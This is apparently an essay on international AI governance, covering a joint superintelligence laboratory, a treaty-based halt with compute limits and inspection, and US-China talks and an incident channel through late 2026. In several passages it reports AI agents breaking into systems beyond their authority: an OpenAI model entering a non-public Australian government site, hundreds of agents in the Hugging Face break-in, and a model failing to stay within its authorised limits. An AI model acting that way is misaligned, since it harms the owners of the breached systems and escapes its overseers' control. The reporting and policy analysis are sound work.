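Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets, but Soviet spies worked inside it. Bostrom thinks an international laboratory would be even harder to protect, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. If each of 1,000 researchers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the main secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63%.

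MAGIC would let many countries join the ban on outside projects but allow only a few carefully chosen people to do the most advanced research. That would reduce leaks, but it would leave most members unable to check what the laboratory was doing. Even the laboratory's safety research could be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it. For example, a technique that let a small, easily understood model do the work of a large one could also make the largest models much more powerful.

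### A monopoly that answers to nobody

A project with no competitors could take its time, but it would also concentrate power. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper on MAGIC, promises democratic oversight, with world leaders and AI experts deciding which developments are safe. Voters would probably struggle to judge those decisions, because the laboratory would be secret and there would be no other project to compare it with. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

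Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to be less likely than a single country to slide into dictatorship, because members who fear each other will insist on checks. Its treaty would forbid an AI loyal to any one country or person. Bostrom relies on a company and its host government to restrain each other. But he thinks that if AI advances very quickly, there will be no time to write rules, so the outcome will depend increasingly on the judgement of the few people in key positions. The same would be true of an international laboratory.

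### Getting governments to agree in time

Tomasik expects governments to take over AI development eventually, and thinks a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who would find it harder to coordinate. He is less hopeful about arms control. He cites the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a military technology that it wanted and could build. But Tomasik also mentions the bans on biological weapons and blinding lasers, and countries in a joint project would at least get something in return for their restraint. He thinks the best hope may be some form of world government, and that weaker nationalism would help by making rivals less hostile.

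Tomasik also considered whether it was wise to discuss an AI race in public, since governments might respond by starting one. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, about an intelligence explosion. They agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Tomasik decided that open discussion was still worth the risk, partly because governments that thought about the problem decades ahead would have time to negotiate, though they may no longer have that long.

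In 2025 Bostrom called the chance that the United States and China would both close their own projects for a joint one "quite remote". Forethought thinks agreement would become more likely if American leaders came to expect an intelligence explosion. It also thinks allies have some leverage. The Netherlands, for instance, could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a 2018 workshop, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommend starting with concrete, lower-stakes problems, so that governments have working arrangements and people who trust each other before they need them.

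## Could countries agree to halt, and could compliance be checked?

Supporters of a moratorium, or halt, want nobody to build superintelligence, even in a common project, until people know how to do so safely. Governments wouldn't have to divide votes or profits, as they would in a common project, but each would need good evidence that the others had stopped.

### What the proposals ask for

The best-known call for a halt is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on October 22, 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the conservative commentator Steve Bannon among the supporters,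 and the AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatories.

The Statement doesn't specify who would decide that the conditions had been met, or how the prohibition would work. The second condition is especially hard to apply abroad, since a government without free elections could announce that its people agreed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. As long as nobody can meet that demand, the proposal has the same effect as a ban.

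The research institute MIRI has published much more detailed plans. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere on demand. A halt would come later and last until the field was justifiably confident that it could continue without risking catastrophe. Governments that doubt the danger could still want the Off Switch as a precaution.

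Barnett and Scher compare an international halt with an American national project, light regulation and mutual sabotage. They rate a halt's risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low, and its risk of locking in a bad world order as medium. These ratings are their own judgements, and the one for war seems too low, because countries would have to enforce the halt against anyone who ignored it.

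Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn the plan into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tried to include every country. Its members would accept these rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025, used about three times as many.
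- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared and monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, make its training much cheaper, or help people evade the limits.

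Members would deny AI chips to countries outside the coalition. They would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to disrupting the offending project. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They think an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China would gain perhaps a couple of years.

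The limit would set a clear red line, which mutual sabotage lacks. Under the draft, members would assume that anyone who trained a model above the limit without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent.

### What the public says about a halt

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that its supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. 64% then opposed developing it under current conditions, including 30% of all respondents who said nobody should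 ever develop it. The rest of the 64% wanted developers to show first that they could make it safe and controllable.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, in the same survey, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. These are different policies, but at least 37% must have supported both. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone, even people who were unsure, except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible".

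A later poll shows how much the alternative matters. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points:

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | Standards, 66% to 21% |

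In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This is limited evidence of support for a halt, because the statement mentioned neither the costs of a halt nor any other policy. The standards in the second question also included measures to stop AI from evading human control, so respondents may have thought the standards would achieve the same thing as a ban.

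Support might also depend on what other countries do. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 59% of respondents called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. A president could probably win public support more easily for a halt that China had joined.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

Ideally, a treaty would limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting compute, which inspectors can measure. The most advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them.

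Inspectors would start at the chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Inspectors would track each chip through manufacture, packaging, sale and installation, and production would stop wherever they couldn't do so. China also makes some AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories too. Taiwan couldn't easily sign a treaty that China leads, but it already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without belonging to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

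Each government would also have 120 days to find the large clusters already on its territory. It could study sales records and electricity use, require owners to report their clusters, and question the engineers who build data centres. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

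Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are computing. Companies would be allowed to keep running existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish this from training new ones. They could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also connect the chips with slow cables to hinder training, because with current methods chips have to exchange much more data during training than when they run a finished model. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

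Counting chips would not reveal whether someone had found a better algorithm. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and probably only hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials would interview such people, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites, and countries could demand to inspect suspicious sites.

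Some of these methods are ready and others are only designs:

| Task | What inspectors could use now | What still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Sales records, satellite images, electricity data | A dependable way to find small clusters |
| Detecting forbidden training | People on site, cameras, slow cables, turning chips off | Tamper-resistant controls inside chips, for checks from a distance |
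| Detecting dangerous uses of existing models | Companies' own monitoring for misuse, such as help with biological weapons | Monitoring that is reliable and covers every dangerous use |
| Detecting forbidden research | Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers | An agreed boundary between permitted and forbidden research |

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress a year later.

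The third row has become more important since August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought that existing AI did not obviously seem capable of bringing superintelligence much closer just by running. Since then, Anthropic's models have taken over a growing share of the company's own research. If countries in a halt kept such models, they would have to check what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

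### How long would a fixed limit work?

Suppose that someone legally owns 16 unmonitored chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching the limit of 10²⁴ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds}$$

or about five years. (Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic.) Larger clusters would reach the limit much sooner:

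| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easily governments could find them, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | The draft allows them without monitoring |
| 100 | 9½ months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 1 month | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably quite easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |

Clusters of a hundred to a thousand chips are the most troublesome because they are hard to find and could break the limit within a year. A single violation would probably not be a disaster with present methods, since Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. But the limit on further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ operations, and even 16 chips could reach it in about six months. Anyone can already download many of the dozens of models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations.

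Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed limit useless. Past progress has cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, three years from now the 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴-operation model in about two months. In a little over four years, training it would take fewer than 10²² operations and so wouldn't require approval. A cheat could even finish sooner by waiting, since training would take five years if it started today, but starting in 18 months with better algorithms would get it done about two and a half years from now.

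The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but to keep pace it would have to cut the allowance from 16 chips to less than one within three years. Governments would then be inspecting ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly for this reason, although they think restricting research is normally a bad idea. If the restrictions slowed improvement to 20% a year, the compute needed to train a model at today's limit would take about 25 years, instead of four, to fall below the approval threshold. But progress can also come in jumps. One study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

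### When inspection gives away secrets

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to check compliance would reveal more than a state could accept. AI's civilian and military uses look almost the same, so a state can pass off a weapons project as a commercial one. AI is also becoming part of both the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might learn trade secrets and military weaknesses.

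Telling military AI from civilian AI matters less for a halt than for a ban on military AI. A compute limit applies equally to a hospital and an army, so inspectors enforcing it don't need to know what a model is for.

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see all the code and data for a training run before approving it, and these are among a company's most valuable secrets. The draft includes safeguards, such as a ban on removing data, but inspectors could still remember what they had seen. For sensitive sites, such as military data centres, it also allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Generals on both sides would probably insist on this, but it would give a government planning a secret project good reason to put it on a military base.

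Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies instead of a universal treaty. Its members would make military AI easy to recognise, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would have a commercial motive to join because governments might pay more for compliant products and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets. The cartel could make an arms race in drones easier to restrain, but it would do little to prevent superintelligence, which a company could build with entirely civilian hardware.

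### What earlier treaties show

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior scientists, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections could have exposed the Soviet programme, and might also have shown Soviet officials that they were wrong about the American one.

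Nuclear treaties have often included checks. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years.

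The contrast favours verification, but it rests on a few cases, and countries may accept inspectors mainly when they already intend to comply. Inspections can also end, as those under the 1987 treaty did after 13 years, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

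Fujimoto and Benz think AI is harder to verify than nuclear weapons because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any expert can repeat, and nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. A compute limit partly avoids this problem, since chips and electricity are physical. However, inspectors would measure the size of a training run, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

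Governments have also left activities they couldn't check out of treaties. The test ban treaty of 1963 covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but allowed those underground, which were hard to detect. A first agreement on AI might similarly cover only data centres with more than 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues consider starting with the largest sites and adding smaller ones within weeks, but point out that this would give states more time to hide the smaller sites.

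The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities under it. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined and later left. The world has survived those failures, but a single failure might be enough to defeat a halt on superintelligence.

### Would someone defect?

Critics of a halt usually say that other countries would ignore it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, as warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive, soon after the Statement appeared, announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

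That is a good argument against an American halt alone, which MIRI also thinks would fail. But in a joint halt, each country can make its own restraint depend on the other's. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such a halt can be stable if both sides fear a catastrophe enough, but the model doesn't cover how each side would know the other had stopped.

Open defection may be harder to prevent than secret cheating. A country that kept 100,000 chips could expel the inspectors and break the limit on the same day. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, would take it about nine and a half months, which would give others some time to respond. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Under MIRI's draft, countries would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, but would concentrate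 them in known places where other countries could disable them.

The halt would therefore still depend partly on the threat of sabotage, which carries some of the same danger of war as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The danger should be smaller, because inspectors would have seen the defector break a rule it had accepted. But its rivals would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

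### Lost benefits and a lasting authority

A halt would also delay whatever good superintelligence could do. MIRI's draft would allow most work on specialised AI, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars. But researchers increasingly do this work with the general-purpose models whose progress the draft would stop.

Suppose a ten-year halt reduced the chance of human extinction from 10% to 5%. Counting only people alive today, it would save about 410 million lives on average. Around 60 million people die every year, so the halt would lose more lives than it saved only if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented more than about two-thirds of all deaths during those ten years. The risk figures are invented, and someone who thought ten years would barely reduce the risk would conclude that the halt would lose more lives than it saved.

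Other critics worry that a body able to monitor the world's computers and researchers could become permanent or oppressive. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. They would also keep the inspectors' powers narrow and their work as open as possible.

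Their plan for ending the halt is less reassuring. They suggest several possible conditions, including years of success in alignment research, but leave the details open. The coalition's governing council could make new decisions only if all its members agreed, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could probably prolong the halt to serve its own interests, and other countries would have no vote. MIRI's medium rating for the risk of a bad lock-in seems fair.

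### Could the danger itself bring agreement?

Carl Shulman argued in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) that the danger of AI could itself motivate an agreement, since losing control of it would hurt the builder too. Fear of the atomic bomb did not save the Baruch Plan, but Stalin had no reason to fear losing control of his own bomb.

Shulman's argument works only if leaders believe in the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. An accident might change their minds, though they might also blame each other for it.

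The two governments would have little time to negotiate a halt. The negotiations that produced START I took nine years, with interruptions. If algorithms kept improving at their past rate for that long, the compute needed for a given ability would fall almost 20,000-fold, and a compute limit that seemed strict when talks began would be far too loose by the time anyone signed. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which need less political support. For example, the two governments could exchange lists of their largest data centres and let inspectors practise on a few of them before either agreed to a halt.

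## What have governments and companies agreed so far?

The United States and China have signed declarations, held talks and promised to warn each other about serious incidents, and companies have made their own promises. Almost none of these commitments are legally binding. The two countries have not exchanged lists of data centres or accepted any limit on the AI they may build.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

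The United States and China first jointly recognised the dangers of advanced AI at a British summit in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. They resolved to study the risks together, but the declaration did not oblige anyone to test or delay a model or to report an accident. Leading companies and a smaller group of governments, without China, also agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

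At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to say what level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model that they couldn't keep below that level. This resembles a conditional halt, except that each company sets its own limit and decides for itself whether it has crossed that limit.

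The United States and China began separate talks after President Biden met President Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. The American delegation arrived in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes, but the talks stalled because the Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI and the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls. The American election was also only months away, which may have given China less reason to make concessions.

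In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the published wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the accord "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found little interest. In February 2025, China signed the closing statement of the next AI summit, in Paris, but the United States refused to.

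The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits each year but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to talk, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

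China is keener on the UN. World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理* reports that in November 2026 the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers called for stronger multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the UN. China also had a commercial reason to be friendly to the Netherlands, because American restrictions stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its newest chipmaking machines.

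### Why the two governments started talking again

Direct talks resumed in spring 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had impressed Chinese technologists. Many people in government and industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into banks, hospitals and government databases. The Los Angeles Times reported that shared alarm about Mythos led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. This danger was much easier to agree on than runaway AI, since criminals could use such a model to steal from banks in either country.

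It may also explain why the US Treasury took charge. By May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses that such models could exploit. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading. He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", so China was being asked to accept a standard more than to help write one.

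Few people in Washington wanted formal talks. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that policymakers thought they were in a winner-takes-all race. Many also felt that China had benefited more than the United States from earlier agreements on trade and cybersecurity. China could argue that if only American companies were trying to build AGI, it was up to the Americans to stop.

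Incidents involving AI agents gave both governments a more specific reason to talk during the summer. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during internal training and testing. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had seen any individual patient's records. In July, nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to VOA.

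No government ordered either intrusion. But if the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to work out whether the intrusion was an accident or an American attack.

### One dialogue with two names

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments held an official AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called it the first under their trade consultation arrangement, Yicai reported. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to United Daily News. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

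The governments describe the dialogue differently. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares their public statements:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subjects | Testing models before release, human authority over important decisions, incident alerts | The risks and benefits of AI |

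The White House said both leaders preferred the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so its use doesn't mean the two countries are negotiating about machines far more capable than people. The difference in subjects is more important than the name, because a dialogue about benefits gives China an opening to ask for better access to American technology, which the United States doesn't want to discuss.

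Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks helps because senior officials on both sides already meet often. But it also ties AI safety to trade issues such as tariffs and soybeans. The two countries' trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily stop too.

### November 2026

Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also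 warned that their interests would not always coincide.

Two days later, an editorial in China Daily accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Chinese officials had made much the same complaint in Geneva. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

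Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Such an agreement would go far beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

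Bessent gave two versions of the agreement between Trump and Xi in the same interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans must be involved in any military decision, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own targets would break the first rule but might not break the second.

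The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told reporters that some minimal safeguards would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

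TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even a government that follows the rule honestly could achieve little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments say clearly which decisions humans must make. For example, an officer who approves a target every ten seconds is involved in each decision but has no time to question it.

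The two governments set the second round of the dialogue for November 27, according to United Daily News, and Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In a Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri argues that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. This overlaps with Bessent's interest in testing, and it might be easier to agree on than most subjects because each government could impose the rules on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors.

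### Which incidents must they report?

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but the governments have not said what they must report, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Experts have suggested several rules:

- **Unauthorised access.** Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission.
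- **Serious harm.** Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- **Cause and target.** Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thinks news of any incident that affects nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

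Under Triolo's rule, the United States would have had to tell China about the Hugging Face break-in, but perhaps not about the Australian one, since Australia is neither the United States nor China. Under Chan's rule, the United States might not have had to report either break-in.

Triolo adds that each government first needs a law or some other system that makes its own companies report incidents. Even then, warnings may come late, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI worked out only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

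A channel could even make a crisis worse if the two sides understood the rules differently. Suppose Chinese engineers find American AI agents inside a power company's network, and one in five such intrusions is a deliberate attack. China believes the United States reports 90% of its accidents, and that an attacker would falsely claim an accident only 10% of the time. If an alert arrives, China can put the chance of an attack at about 3%. If none arrives, the chance rises to 69%. But American officials may have stayed silent because they thought the accident was too small to report. China would be much more alarmed than it would have been without the channel.

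Alerts also have to be believable. If attackers always claimed to have made a mistake, the chance of an attack would be about 22% after an alert, slightly higher than before it. The United States would need to send technical details that Chinese engineers could check, such as which model was involved and what it had been told to do. Those details could reveal how the model works or how Americans monitor it. Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

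EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. A similar rule for AI would require a government to make its company shut down the agents, which neither government has publicly promised to do.

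Governments do not always use the communication channels they have. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks the talks can help each side understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks a simple conversation about risks is the most realistic short-term goal.

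### What companies have done

The companies that build the most advanced AI have sometimes gone further than their governments. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

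In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses are encouraging because they show that a leading company will sometimes stop work when its own systems misbehave, even though its rivals may gain from the delay. But each company alone decided when to stop and can decide when to start again. In a joint pause, companies would need a way to check that the others had stopped too.

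Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down led to one small step in that direction. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could eventually tell one company whether another was keeping a promise.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, none of which limits how capable a company may make its AI. These measures could still help the incident channel if auditors found incidents and the companies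 reported them to the government.

Some people at the companies think much more is needed. On November 22, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and urged AI researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

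### How much of a joint project or a halt exists?

The proposals for building superintelligence together, or for not building it at all, depend on things that governments can do only by agreement. Few of them exist even in outline:

| What the proposals need | What existed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A common laboratory or company, with shared control | Nothing between the United States and China |
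| A limit on how much compute anyone may use for training | Nothing |
| A shared record of where AI chips are | American export licences, which China regards as an attempt to hold it back |
| Inspectors in each other's data centres | Nothing; the White House accord provides for auditors in American companies |
| Common safety tests | An American aim for the dialogue |
| Warnings about accidents | An agreed channel without agreed rules |
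| Penalties for breaking the rules | Nothing |

The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods are closer to Michael Mazarr's confidence-building measures, which are meant to make competition safer without ending it. They could still lead to further agreements, since officials who have handled a few real incidents together would be better prepared to negotiate inspections.

But a channel can work perfectly without making a halt more likely. The United States can report an accident without losing any of its lead, whereas a joint project or a halt would require it to give some of that lead up. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. As long as the administration believes that, it has reason to limit the talks to subjects that do not reduce the lead.
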